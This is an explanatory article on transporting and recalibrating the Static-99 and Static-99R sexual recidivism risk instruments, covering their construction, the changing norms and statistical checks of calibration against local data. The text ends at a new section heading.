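# Transporting and recalibrating recidivism risk instruments across populations and decades

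## What a risk score claims, and why the claim may not travel

An actuarial risk instrument is a fixed set of scored items whose total corresponds to an observed rate of reoffending. An evaluator looks up a few facts about a person, adds the points and reads a probability from a published table. Sandbukt (2020), in *Testing the Static 99r as a risk screen*, describes the method as decision-making by fixed and explicit rules, in contrast to a clinician's overall impression. Prison and probation services use such instruments to decide who gets treatment and how closely to supervise people after release. Courts in parts of the United States also use them when deciding whether to detain a man after his sentence ends.

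The published probabilities are based on people who left particular institutions in particular years. An evaluator who applies them to someone released elsewhere, or decades later, assumes that people with the same score still reoffend at the same rate. That assumption is often false. High scorers usually still reoffend more than low scorers in the new setting, but the probabilities are wrong, and they are too high where reoffending has become rarer. Developers of AI models face a related problem when they use the rate of misbehaviour measured in tests to predict the rate in real use.

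### From case files to a table of rates

Static-99, an instrument for men with a sexual offence, is an example of how such a table is made. Hanson and Thornton (1999), in *Static 99*, built it from two older scales. Karl Hanson worked for Canada's Department of the Solicitor General, and David Thornton for the prison service of England and Wales. Hanson's scale began with seven facts that files commonly record and that correlated at least .11 with sexual reoffending in an earlier pooled analysis. He averaged the correlations among them over seven data sets, with 2,592 offenders in total, and ran a stepwise regression, which keeps a variable only if it adds to what the others already predict. The regression kept four: prior sexual offences, any unrelated victim, any male victim, and age under 25. Thornton's scale came from exploratory work on British data and gave more weight to non-sexual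 crime. Hanson and Thornton simply combined the items of both scales to make Static-99.

They tested the result on four groups, 1,301 men in total. The first group were patients at a secure psychiatric hospital in Montreal. The second were child molesters who left Millbrook, an Ontario prison, between 1958 and 1974. The third came from Oak Ridge, a secure mental health centre in the same province. The fourth included every sexual offender released from prison in England and Wales in 1979, and was the only group not selected for assessment or treatment.

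Hanson and Thornton pooled three of the groups for their table of rates, 1,086 men in total, and left out Oak Ridge because it had no usable dates. They used survival analysis, which estimates reoffending year by year among those who have not yet reoffended, to estimate the share of men with a new sexual conviction after five, ten and fifteen years. Within five years, 5% of the men who scored 0 had a new sexual conviction, compared with 26% of those who scored 4. Among the 129 men who scored 6 or above, the figure was 39% after five years and 52% after fifteen.

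Hanson and Thornton called the similarity of the three groups' rates remarkable, given the differences in country, language and decade, and it gave them some confidence in the table. This support was thin, because two of the groups each came from a single maximum-security institution and the group they had to leave out, from Oak Ridge, had a higher recorded rate. There, 35% of the men reoffended sexually over about ten years, compared with 25% of the English and Welsh men over sixteen. The Oak Ridge figure included arrests and hospital readmissions as well as convictions, and its men had higher scores to begin with, so the data do not show whether the underlying rate differed too.

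Static-99R, the revision of 2009, has the same ten items with new points for age. The items are:

- age at release;
- whether the man has ever lived with a partner for two years;
- a conviction for non-sexual violence alongside the index offence (his most recent sexual offence);
- any earlier conviction for non-sexual violence;
- prior sexual offences;
- the number of earlier sentencing dates;
- convictions for non-contact sexual offences such as exhibitionism;
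- any unrelated victim;
- any stranger victim;
- any male victim.

Most items carry one point. Prior sexual offences carry up to three, and age scores run from +1 for younger men to −3 for the oldest, so totals range from −3 to 12. The original Static-99 gave a point to men under 25 and otherwise ignored age. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (2011), the report on the revision, used data on about 8,000 men to show that this was too crude. Among men with the same Static-99 score, the rate of sexual reoffending was about 2% lower for each additional year of age.

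Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016) restrict the instrument to adult men charged with or convicted of a sexual offence against a child or a non-consenting adult. Men whose only offence is possessing child pornography are excluded. Scoring requires an official criminal record but no interview, and takes between ten minutes and an hour, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Static-99R* profile. Probation officers, psychologists, treatment providers and police do most of the scoring. The Chief Probation Officers of California's *Static 99R* page describes the instrument as the most widely used of its kind in the world, with extensive use in North America, Britain, Australia and much of Europe. The California Megan's Law website, the state's public register of offenders, explains it to lay readers on its *Static-99R* page.

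Trained scorers mostly agree with one another. The coding rules report one exception, from commitment cases in Texas, where agreement was .84 or higher between experts on the same side (on a scale with a maximum of 1) but only in the .60s between experts on opposing sides.

### What counts as reoffending, and how often it happens

Recidivism means a new recorded offence within a stated period, and each study defines which records count. A man who is charged with a new sexual offence and then acquitted is a recidivist in a study that counts charges, but not in one that counts only convictions. Static-99R defines recidivism as a new charge or conviction, but only convictions were available for roughly half of the samples behind its tables. Neither kind of study counts unreported offences, so every published rate understates the true one.

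The follow-up period is how long researchers check for a new offence. A man who first reoffends in his seventh year after release counts as a non-recidivist at five years but a recidivist at ten, so a recidivism rate means very little without its follow-up period.

The base rate is the share of a group that reoffends within the follow-up period. If 50 of 1,000 released men reoffend within five years, it is 5%. Base rates differ widely between groups, and differences in scores often don't explain why. The samples in *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* included 1,278 men from Swedish prisons, of whom 5.4% had a new sexual conviction within five years, and 169 American men under community supervision, of whom 29.6% had a new sexual charge. The Swedish men averaged 2.4 points on Static-99 and the Americans 2.0, yet the Americans' recorded reoffending rate was more than five times as high.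 Counting charges in one sample and convictions in the other may account for part of the gap, though earlier analyses of these samples found no consistent difference between the two definitions.

Norms are published tables used to interpret a score. For a Static-99R score of 4, the *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a percentile (about the 80th), a risk ratio (1.94 times the rate of a man with the median score of 2) and a sexual recidivism rate of 9.2% over five years and 13.9% over ten. Only the recidivism rates estimate how likely a man with that score is to reoffend, since the percentile and risk ratio compare him with other offenders.

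### Ranking and probability

Discrimination is how well the scores rank those who reoffend above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen recidivist has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-recidivist. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Static-99R reaches about 0.70, so the recidivist has the higher score in about seven in ten pairs. Public Safety Canada lists this moderate accuracy among the instrument's weaknesses. Halving every probability in the table would not change the AUC, because it depends only on how the scores rank people. But the AUC does fall when the scores are less spread out, as in a group made up entirely of high-risk men, even if each score keeps its usual reoffending rate.

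Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed rates. Suppose the table's probabilities for 100 men add up to 20 expected recidivists. If about 20 reoffend, the table is well calibrated for that group as a whole. If only 10 do, the table has predicted twice as many recidivists as there were (an E/O index, expected over observed, of 2). This can happen even when the scores rank the men perfectly, with the 10 recidivists scoring highest. Hanson (2017), in *Assessing the Calibration of Actuarial Risk Scales*, therefore asks for evidence on both ranking and calibration. The new age points barely improved the ranking, but they brought the predicted rates for older men substantially closer to the observed rates.

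Whether a score's ranking or its probabilities matter depends on the decision. A prison with 50 treatment places and 500 candidates needs only to have them ranked by risk, but a court that must decide whether a man is more likely than not to reoffend needs the probability, and a table whose probabilities are off by a factor of two could lead it to the wrong answer.

Transportability is whether discrimination and calibration hold in a population or period other than the one the instrument was built on. A Canadian instrument's discrimination might hold in Norway, where it ranks prisoners as well as it does in Canada, even though it is miscalibrated and estimates their risk at double the true level. Recalibration keeps the instrument's items but adjusts the link between score and probability to fit new data. Norway might keep all ten questions, for example, but change the probability for a score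 of 6 from 18% to 9%. Renorming replaces the published tables with tables from newer or more suitable samples. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative-risk differences implied by Static-99R scores* summarises a 2021 study in which Seung Lee and Karl Hanson renormed Static-99R, and the five-year recidivism rate for a score of 2 fell from 5.6% to 4.6%.

Sreenivasan, Weinberger and colleagues (2010) argue in *Alice In Actuarial-Land* that the probabilities should not be applied to individuals, because that requires a representative sample and a uniform measure of outcome, and the studies behind Static-99 and Static-99R offer neither. The samples do mix charges with convictions, and ordinary prison releases with treatment programmes and commitment evaluations. This weakens the case for the probabilities more than the case for the ranking, which has been much the same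 across samples that differ in these ways.

### The same instrument at two base rates

An instrument can rank people well and still give inaccurate probabilities of reoffending. For example, suppose an instrument flags 70% of the people who will reoffend and 35% of those who will not, and we apply it to two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 10% and the other with a base rate of 5%.

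| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivists | 100 | 50 |
| Recidivists flagged (70%) | 70 | 35 |
| Non-recidivists | 900 | 950 |
| Non-recidivists flagged (35%) | 315 | 332.5 |
| All flagged | 385 | 367.5 |
| Share of flagged who reoffend | 18.2% | 9.5% |
| Share of unflagged who reoffend | 4.9% | 2.4% |

The instrument separates people who reoffend from those who don't equally well in both groups. It has only two possible results, flagged or not, and its AUC is 0.675 in each group (counting ties as half). But a flagged person has an 18.2% chance of reoffending in the first group and a 9.5% chance in the second. Applying the first group's reoffending rates to the second would therefore overstate the risk of both flagged and unflagged people by a factor of about two.

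A flag doubles the odds of reoffending, whatever they were before, because it is twice as common among recidivists (70%) as among non-recidivists (35%). At a base rate of 10%, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of 18.2%. At a base rate of 5%, it raises them from 1:19 to 2:19, or 9.5%. A flagged person's probability of reoffending therefore depends on the population's starting odds as well as the instrument's doubling of them.

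For an instrument with many possible scores, researchers usually write the same idea as a logistic equation:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = B0 + B1 × score

Here p is the probability of reoffending within the follow-up period, and its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. B0 is the log odds for a person with a score of zero, so it reflects the base rate. B1 is the increase in log odds for each extra point, so it reflects how well the score ranks people by risk. The five-year rates that Helmus and colleagues publish for routine samples (roughly unselected groups from a correctional system) fit a B0 of about −3.78 and a B1 of about 0.373. For a score of 6, the sum is −1.54, which gives odds of 0.214 and a probability of 17.6%.

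If the base rate falls from 10% to 5%, as in the table above, while the score distributions of recidivists and non-recidivists stay the same, the starting odds drop from 1 to 9 to 1 to 19. This lowers B0 by 0.75 and leaves B1 unchanged. A score of 6 now corresponds to a recidivism rate of 9.2%, which was the old rate for a score of 4, so on Static-99R's scale the fall in the base rate has the same effect as subtracting two points from every man's score. The men's rank order and the AUC do not change.

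B1 can also be wrong on its own. If local records rarely mention whether a victim was a stranger, scores predict recidivism less well, and the true B1 is smaller than the published one. The table then overstates the probability of recidivism for high scorers and understates it for low scorers. These errors may cancel, so that the expected number of recidivists for the whole group is still right.

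In practice, B0 seems less stable than B1. According to Palo Alto University's summary, Lee and Hanson compared 12 routine samples totaling more than 7,000 men and found that the base-rate term, which they defined at a score of 2 instead of zero, varied significantly between samples. B1 varied no more than expected by chance. That is decent evidence that the ranking is stable among ordinary releases, though with only 483 recidivists across all the samples, the comparison could have missed a modest difference in B1. The evidence does not extend to every group. In samples that authorities had already selected as high-risk, the workbook's five-year rates rise only from 11.3% at a score of 2 to 25.7% at a score of 6, which implies a B1 of roughly 0.25.

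Someone who wants to use the table in a new place or decade should therefore first follow a local group for the full period and compare the number of recidivists the table predicts with the number observed. If the numbers differ, the cause may be how the local study counts offences, how the men came to be in the group, or a real change in reoffending. The evaluator should find the cause before repairing the table, because a service whose records miss half of all new convictions could recalibrate to them perfectly and end up with a table that halves everyone's estimated risk. If only B0 is off, a single correction shifts every probability, but if B1 is off too, the repair takes more data. The evaluator can then report the new probability, along with the group, outcome and follow-up period behind it.

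## How Static-99's published rates came to be too high and were replaced

Hanson and Thornton put the year in Static-99's name because they regarded the scale as that year's version of a work in progress. Evaluators used its first table of rates for almost a decade. By 2008 the developers had found that men in newer samples reoffended less often than the table predicted for their scores. In response, they issued new rate tables and, in 2009, changed the points for age. They revised the tables again in 2016 and 2021.

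### The men behind the first table

The 1,086 men in the original table came from three groups. The Ontario men and the English and Welsh men had all left prison by the end of 1979, while a Montreal hospital treated the third group between 1978 and 1993. Follow-up averaged 23 years for the Ontario men, 16 for the English and Welsh men, and four for the Montreal patients. The table's ten- and fifteen-year rates therefore come mostly from men who left prison before 1980.

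Hanson and Thornton calculated the rate for each score separately. Each score from 0 to 5 had only 100 to 206 men, so chance visibly affected the rates. Men who scored 1 had a lower ten-year rate (7%) than men who scored 0 (11%), and the five-year rate jumped from 12% at a score of 3 to 26% at a score of 4. Later editions fit one logistic curve to all the scores, so the rates rise smoothly and an odd result at a single score matters less.

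The files were also incomplete. Neither the Montreal nor the Millbrook records had the item on non-contact offences, and the item on stranger victims was missing for all the Montreal men and about half the Millbrook men. If the researchers counted missing items as zero, some men scored lower than they would have with complete files, and the table listed their reoffending under those lower scores. That would make the rates a little too high for anyone with a complete file.

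Hanson and Thornton expected people to use the table for decisions that depend on a threshold, such as whether a man's risk exceeds 50%. They pointed out that about 12% of the men scored 6 or more, and that this group's long-term rate of sexual reoffending was above 50%. That rate, which was based on 129 men, was probably the most important figure in the report for a court applying a "more likely than not" standard.

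### Newer samples reoffended less

Static-99's developers could not reproduce its original recidivism rates in newer studies. According to Sreenivasan and colleagues, the developers explained that the original rates reflected the 1970s and 1980s, and that sexual recidivism had since fallen in Canada and the United States.

*Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* lists the 24 samples gathered for the renorming, which include 8,390 men from Canada, the United States, Britain and five other countries. About 81% of the men left custody in 1990 or later. The men in these samples averaged 3.0 points on Static-99, close to the 3.2 average in the original table. Among the 5,937 men with at least five years of follow-up, 11.1% reoffended sexually within five years, compared with 18% in the original table. The difference in average score would account for only about one percentage point of that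 gap.

Some of the samples differed more from one another than from the original table. In one, 299 men from Canadian federal custody averaged 3.3 points, and 3.7% had a new sexual conviction within five years. In another, men whom Canadian authorities had identified as high-risk averaged 5.5 points, and 11.7% had a new sexual charge. Men evaluated for commitment at Bridgewater, a Massachusetts state hospital, scored lower than the high-risk Canadians, averaging 4.5 points, but their rate was about twice as high, at 24.7%. The Bridgewater men left between 1957 and 1986, and the high-risk Canadians between 1994 and 2007.

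Leslie Helmus, who assembled the samples for a 2009 master's thesis, found no consistent differences between men released in different periods, even though these comparisons seem to support the developers' explanation that reoffending had fallen over time. The best single predictor of a sample's reoffending rate was whether it was routine or selected in some way. But selection can't fully explain the original table, because the English and Welsh group included every sexual offender released in 1979 and still reoffended at about the same rate as the two selected groups.

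In 2008 the developers posted several replacement tables on their website, including separate ones for treated and untreated high-risk men in Canada. They suggested that evaluators take these as the boundaries of a man's risk and use professional judgement to place him between them, at least until more research was available.

### New points for age

New rate tables could not correct the original instrument's crude treatment of age, because they would still give the same probability to a man of 30 and a man of 65 with the same score. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* shows this problem in the developers' own data. They fitted new rates to those data, which made the total number of expected recidivists match the number observed. They then compared expected and observed recidivists within each age group, first with the old age point and then with the new ones.

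| Age at release | Men | Observed recidivists | Expected, old age point | Expected, new age points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 1,405 | 211 | 191.4 | 217.6 |
| 30s | 1,839 | 239 | 209.2 | 240.6 |
| 40s | 1,448 | 123 | 142.9 | 114.7 |
| 50s | 656 | 52 | 58.7 | 47.2 |
| 60s | 313 | 9 | 27.5 | 13.4 |
| 70 and over | 79 | 3 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Total | 5,740 | 637 | 636.9 | 637.1 |

With the original age point, the instrument predicted the right total number of recidivists, but three times too many among men in their sixties (an E/O index of 3.06) and slightly too few among men under 40. The new age points removed most of this error. They still predicted 13.4 recidivists among men in their sixties, against 9 observed, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

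Of 8,106 men, the team used the 5,714 with less than ten years of follow-up to develop the age points and kept the other 2,392 for testing. The 2021 workbook describes this division as random, which does not match the original account. Two of the researchers analysed the development data independently, without access to the test data. They wanted whole numbers, a score of zero at the median age of 39, and each point to represent a change in risk of about a third, like the instrument's other points. One proposal gave two points to men under 35 and none to men between 35 and 59. The other gave one point under 35, none from 35 to 39, and minus one from 40 to 59. Both subtracted three points for men aged 60 or over. The team adopted the second proposal, which did better on six of seven statistical measures, though by trivial margins.

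In the test data, Static-99R predicted 21.1 recidivists among men aged 50 and over, Static-99 predicted 32, and 20 men reoffended. This is good evidence that the correction did not merely fit quirks of the development data. The revised age points suit sexual reoffending better than violent reoffending in general, which falls more steeply with age. In the full data, Static-99R still predicted 58% too many violent recidivists among men over 50.

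Wollert and colleagues had proposed a different repair, with a separate rate table for each age group. To calculate the rates, they assumed that a score's likelihood ratio (the share of recidivists with that score divided by the share of non-recidivists with it) stays the same from one population to another. The developers objected that the ratio changes when a group contains more high scorers, even if the reoffending rate at every score stays the same. They also thought separate tables would leave too few older men in each cell. Their whole data set contained only eight men aged 60 or over with a high Static-99R score.

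The new age points complicate comparisons between the old and new tables. A man of 30 scores one point higher on Static-99R than on Static-99, a man of 45 scores one point lower, and a man of 62 scores three points lower. The two scores are the same only for men under 25 or aged 35 to 39.

### New rates, and new groups to take them from

The developers released Static-99R in the autumn of 2009 with four sets of rates. One was for routine samples and another was for all non-routine samples together. The other two were for subgroups of the non-routine samples, men selected for treatment and men selected as high-risk and high-need. Brian Abbott and Karen Franklin, two critics of the instrument, called the instructions for choosing among these groups confusing and speculative. They also argued that no research showed that choosing a group other than the routine one made the estimates more accurate.

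Helmus and four colleagues published a fuller analysis of the variation in 2012. They estimated the logistic equation for Static-99R separately in 23 samples, totalling 8,106 men, and combined the results by meta-analysis. The instrument's ability to rank men was very consistent across the samples, but the predicted rate for any given score varied by much more than chance would explain. They noted that researchers had studied how well such instruments rank people at length but had hardly studied their calibration. Helmus and colleagues still cite this analysis in the 2021 workbook, as a source for the statement that average five-year rates in routine (unselected) samples lie between 5% and 15%.

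Separate tables make sense only if the groups behind them reoffend at different rates. Hanson, Thornton and colleagues (2016) tested this in *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?*, using 21 studies and 8,805 men. Sandbukt puts the overall five-year rate in these studies, across eight countries, at 9.8%. Hanson's team found strong evidence that men in routine samples were less likely to reoffend sexually than men in the other samples. The 2021 workbook keeps separate rates for the routine and high-risk/high-need groups but drops those for men selected for treatment.

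The same revision removed the Bridgewater men from the high-risk group, which made the group much smaller and its estimates less precise. *The 2015 static-99r*, a response by other researchers, proposed going back to the 2009 high-risk group with Bridgewater included, because the larger sample gives narrower confidence intervals. But the Bridgewater men mostly left custody before 1980, and a narrow interval around an outdated rate may mislead a court more than a wide interval around a recent one. For a score of 4, the choice makes little difference. The 2009 high-risk rate was 20.1% over five years, within the interval of 14.5% to 20.5% around the revised rate of 17.3%.

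Lee and Hanson's 2021 renorming of the routine table used 12 samples totalling 7,224 men. According to Palo Alto University, it lowered the five-year rate from 20.5% to 17.6% for a score of 6, and by one point for a score of 2. The update added one sample from California and one from New Jersey and extended another Californian sample, so part of the fall may reflect the change in samples rather than a change in behaviour.

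The table below shows five-year sexual reoffending rates for three scores under successive norms. The 2009 rates come from a case that Sreenivasan and colleagues worked through, and the 2016 routine rate for a score of 4 is interpolated from the published rates for 2 and 6.

| Norms | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, Static-99 | 9% | 26% | 37% |
| 2009, Static-99R, routine | – | 8.7% | – |
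| 2009, Static-99R, high-risk/high-need | – | 20.1% | – |
| 2016, Static-99R, routine | 5.6% | about 11% | 20.5% |
| 2016, Static-99R, high-risk/high-need | 11.3% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| 2021, Static-99R, routine | 4.6% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

A man released at 37 has the same score on both instruments, so the rows are directly comparable for him. Between 1999 and 2021 his predicted rate fell by about half if he scored 2 or 6, and by almost two-thirds if he scored 4. Most of that fall came with the first replacement. Since 2009 the routine rate for a score of 4 has risen and then fallen, within a range of about two percentage points. The later editions therefore look more like repeated estimates of a similar quantity from changing sets of samples than like a record of steadily falling crime.

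The published confidence intervals understate how uncertain these rates are in a new place. For a score of 2, the 2021 interval runs from 4.0% to 5.2%. Lee and Hanson combined their 12 samples with a fixed-effect meta-analysis, so the interval reflects only the uncertainty in the average of those samples and leaves out the statistically significant differences between jurisdictions. A prison service outside the 12 samples could easily have a true rate for that score below 4% or above 5.2%.

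The 2021 edition also gave ten-year rates for routine samples, which earlier editions had lacked because too few men had reoffended. These rates come from a smaller dataset of six samples, with 1,599 men, 186 of whom reoffended. For a score of 2, the ten-year rate is 7.2%, about one and a half times the five-year rate.

The workbook projects reoffending rates over twenty years, which Helmus and colleagues treat as close to a lifetime. An earlier method doubled the five-year rate, which overestimated long-term reoffending among high scorers. The newer method relies on the finding that the yearly risk of a first new sexual offence, measured in log odds, declines at a constant rate for as long as a man does not reoffend. The researchers used this finding to work out the risk in the first year, project it forward and add up the risk over twenty years. They did this once from the five-year rates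 and once from the ten-year rates, then averaged the results. The projected twenty-year rate is 8.9% for a score of 2 and 31.2% for a score of 6.

Evaluators need to check which edition they are using, because a correctly scored form can still lead to an outdated probability. The September 2021 workbook replaced one from October 2016, and a new non-profit, the Society for the Advancement of Actuarial Risk Needs Assessment, now distributes it. Public Safety Canada keeps the scoring rules in a separate manual and advises evaluators to confirm that their reports use the most recent norms.

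### The complaint about changing norms

The repeated changes angered some of the people who had to use Static-99. Sreenivasan and colleagues reported that by 2010 at least 30 American states used it in decisions about supervising sexual offenders, and at least one required it when evaluating men for commitment. Their main complaint was that courts had relied on the original percentages for almost ten years before the developers described them as out of date. Several sets of replacement norms followed within a year. Sreenivasan and colleagues argued that the numbers had given judges an impression of precision that the research never justified.

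Under the original norms, a man with a score of 6 had a 51% chance of a new sexual conviction within fifteen years. In the 2021 routine table, the projected rate for a score of 6 is 31.2% even after twenty years. It does not pass 50% until a score of 8, and only about 1.5% of men in routine Canadian samples score that high. An evaluator who used the original table in good faith could therefore have told a court that a man with a score of 6 was more likely than not to reoffend, when the current estimate is less than one in three.

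Some delay in correcting the table was unavoidable because, as Hanson and Thornton had warned, sexual recidivism is so rare that new studies need many years before their results mean much. But in 2004 Niklas Långström published a study of the Swedish prisoners, who had an average Static-99 score of 2.4 and a five-year rate of 5.4%. The original table gave 9% for a score of 2 and 12% for a score of 3. Although one country's results would not have justified a new table for everyone, the developers would have had reason to warn evaluators then, four years before they announced that the rates needed replacing.

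Sreenivasan and colleagues illustrate the confusion with an invented 62-year-old man who has served three sentences for violent sexual assaults and is waiting for a commitment trial. He scores 7 on Static-99, for which the original table gives a five-year rate of 39%. The various 2008 norms give rates between 17.4% and 32.7%, and a separate age correction gives 9.1% for men over 60. On Static-99R, his rate is 8.7% in the routine table and 20.1% in the high-risk table. Sreenivasan and colleagues conclude that the instrument places him somewhere between low and high risk, and that the developers left professional judgement to decide where.

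Much of this spread has identifiable causes. In the 2021 routine table, a man of 37 with Mr. X's record scores 7 and has a five-year rate of 23.7%, while Mr. X, at 62, scores 4 and has a rate of 9.2%. The original table gave both men 39%, so the new age points lower Mr. X's estimate about as much as the new rates do. The rest of the spread comes from the choice of comparison group, since the high-risk table still gives him 17.3%. The critics also make the spread look wider than it was by comparing 8.7%, a five-year rate, with 29.6%, a ten-year rate.

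They worried that a low percentage for Mr. X might lead to the release of a dangerous man. He has admitted to 20 victims, and laboratory testing showed arousal to coerced sex, but neither fact raises his score. His serious illnesses and completed treatment do not lower it. Only 27 men in their sixties scored 4 or 5 in the data behind the new age points, so his predicted rate of 9.2% depends heavily on how younger men with the same score behaved. A court has good reason to treat that rate as a starting point.

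The fact that Static-99's published rates were too high doesn't mean clinicians should go back to relying on their own impressions. Hanson and Thornton report an average correlation with sexual reoffending of .10 for unstructured professional judgement and .33 for Static-99. These correlations measure how well each method ranks offenders, not how well clinicians estimate probabilities. But an evaluator who distrusts the published rates has little reason to expect an unaided estimate to be more accurate.

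Sreenivasan and colleagues also objected to the quality of the samples. Of the six American samples behind the 2009 norms, only one had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and the Bridgewater data were as old as the data the renorming was meant to replace. The developers later removed Bridgewater and published both the 2012 meta-analysis and the 2021 update in peer-reviewed journals. Some of the underlying studies are still unpublished, including a University of Leicester master's thesis on Canadian offenders and a technical report from North Dakota.

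The developers answer the broader complaint by arguing that an actuarial instrument has to change. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* argues that no set of item weights is likely to stay optimal, because the offender population changes. It also says that a revision should rest on stronger evidence than the existing version does and should matter for a substantial number of people. In the passages that Palo Alto University quotes, Lee and Hanson add that courts can absorb frequent small updates more easily than large corrections many years apart. They consider the 2021 changes too small to affect most decisions.

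That is a sound argument for the updates of 2016 and 2021, but a weaker defence of the first decade, when the developers left one table in place until it needed the kind of large correction that Lee and Hanson warn about. Even frequent updating cannot make the norms fully current, since a five-year rate always describes people who left custody more than five years earlier. Eight of the 12 routine samples in the 2021 edition consist of men who left custody or began supervision between 1976 and 2005, with a median year of 1997.

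## Checking whether the predicted rates hold locally

Comparing the predicted number of recidivists with the observed number is simple arithmetic. Most errors come from earlier decisions about which records to count and which men to include.

### The outcome, the follow-up and the men

The local study has to count the same kind of record that the norms are based on. *The Problem with Assumptions* (Lave, Prescott and Bridges, 2021) cites a Minnesota study of 3,166 people released after a sexual offence. Over an average follow-up of 8.4 years, 12% had a new arrest for a sexual offence, 10% had a new conviction and 7% had gone back to prison. A table that predicted 10% would look slightly too low against the arrests (an E/O of 0.83), correct against the convictions, and far too high against the returns to prison (1.43). Static-99R counts charges as well as convictions, so a local check of it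 should too.

The follow-up period also has to match the one used for the predicted rates. For a five-year table, the researcher takes men released at least five years before the records end and counts only reoffending within five years of release. The researcher should select the sample by release date alone. Dropping men released more recently but keeping the few who have already reoffended makes the observed rate too high.

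A table can also be accurate for one length of follow-up and inaccurate for another. Hanson, Lee and Thornton (2022), in *Long Term Recidivism Rates Among Individuals at High Risk to Sexually Reoffend*, followed 190 high-risk Canadian men for 20 years and compared their recidivism rates with those in Static-99R's high-risk table. The table predicted 44% more recidivists than were observed at five years, but the right number at twenty.

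The local group should include everyone the service released in the chosen years, or a random sample of them. If it includes only men referred for treatment, their reoffending rates may differ from the table's because of who was referred. Researchers should also use the scores officers gave at the time, even if a trained research team could score the files better, because the service will turn officers' scores into probabilities. Palo Alto University's *But does it actually work?* summarises a 2021 analysis by Leslie Helmus and colleagues that pooled 15 such field studies of Static-99R. The instrument ranked men by risk significantly better in services with suitable training than in services whose training was unknown.

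Local records can miss reoffending by men who have left the area. A man deported the month after his release, for example, can't be convicted again locally, so counting him as a non-recidivist lowers the observed rate. In research that Palo Alto University quotes, Latino men in the United States seemed to reoffend less than Static-99R's norms predicted, but the gap largely closed once researchers excluded those who had been deported.

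Missing files can push the rate the other way. In a 1993 Canadian study, 22 men over 50 had no police record left, and the researchers assumed they were dead. But Canada's federal police were more likely to keep the files of active offenders, so a missing file may instead mean a man never reoffended. Karl Hanson, who had led the study, agreed when one of the critics raised this. He said he had coded such cases both ways in different studies because one choice inflates the rate and the other deflates it. A local check can calculate the rate both ways and report the difference.

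### Expected and observed recidivists

The expected number of recidivists is the sum of the men's predicted probabilities:

E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

O is the number observed. An approximate 95% interval for the E/O index, the subject of Hanson's 2017 primer, is:

E/O × exp(±1.96 × √(1/O))

The interval depends on O because the standard deviation of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, which gives a relative error of about 1/√O. The formula treats E as exact, so it leaves out any uncertainty in the norms.

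Suppose a service released 1,000 men, each with a Static-99R score of 2, 4 or 6, and 60 of them reoffended within five years. The predicted rates below come from the 2021 routine norms.

| Score | Men | Predicted rate | Expected | Observed | E/O | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 4.6% | 23.0 | 14 | 1.64 | 0.97–2.77 |
| 4 | 300 | 9.2% | 27.6 | 20 | 1.38 | 0.89–2.14 |
| 6 | 200 | 17.6% | 35.2 | 26 | 1.35 | 0.92–1.99 |
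| All | 1,000 | 8.6% | 85.8 | 60 | 1.43 | 1.11–1.84 |

The table overpredicts for the group as a whole, since the whole-group interval excludes 1. But the intervals for the three single scores all include 1, so someone who looked only at those rows could conclude that nothing was wrong. Score bands are still worth checking because errors in different bands can cancel in the total, but a few wide bands are more informative than a dozen narrow ones.

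The number of recidivists limits the precision of a check, however large the sample. The next table gives the interval around an E/O of 1 and the number of men a service would have to follow if 5% reoffend.

| Recidivists observed | 95% interval | Men needed at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54–1.86 | 200 |
| 25 | 0.68–1.48 | 500 |
| 50 | 0.76–1.32 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.82–1.22 | 2,000 |
| 400 | 0.91–1.10 | 8,000 |

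With 10 recidivists, an E/O of 1 is compatible with a table that predicts almost twice as many recidivists as it should. Even a whole country may have too few recidivists for a precise check. *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen* (Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues, 2020) studied 858 men released from Norwegian prisons, of whom only 29 had a new sexual offence in about six years. If a table had predicted 41 recidivists, the E/O would be 1.41 with an interval from 0.98 to 2.03, so the researchers could not have told whether the table was accurate or predicted double the true rate. A small service in this position can pool its data with similar services or wait for more releases, but it should not report "no significant miscalibration" as if that meant the table was accurate.

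### The intercept, the slope and the plot

A regression uses all the men at once instead of splitting them into bands:

logit(local p) = a + b × logit(predicted p)

For Static-99R, the calibration slope b equals the local B1 (the increase in log odds per point) divided by the published B1. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread out by the right amount. If the slope is below 1 they are too spread out, and if it is above 1 they are too close together.

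The researcher gets the calibration intercept by fixing b at 1 and estimating only a. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the table overpredicts. An intercept of −0.5 means the local odds are about 39% lower than the table's at every score.

The intercept a and the slope b need separate fits. If the 2021 norms are exactly right at a score of 3 but the local slope is 0.8, the true rate is 2.1% at a score of −1, where the table gives 1.6%, and 23.7% at a score of 8, where it gives 31.1%. Fitting a and b together would give an a of −0.53, which looks like serious overprediction. But that value is the gap between the true and predicted logits at a predicted risk of 50%, where the predicted logit is zero, and very few men have a predicted risk that high.

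A calibration plot may reveal problems that neither number captures, such as a table that is inaccurate only at the top scores. The researcher plots the observed rate for each band against its predicted rate, with an interval around each point. Accurate predictions fall on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overprediction. The highest scores usually have the fewest men and the widest intervals, so a single point off the diagonal there is weak evidence of a problem.

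A good AUC can't replace any of these checks, because it is calculated without the table's probabilities. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good AUC either. Course notes from the University of California, San Francisco, describe an imaginary forecaster who gives every patient the group's base rate. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their AUC is 0.5 because every patient gets the same forecast.

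### Two tables, one province

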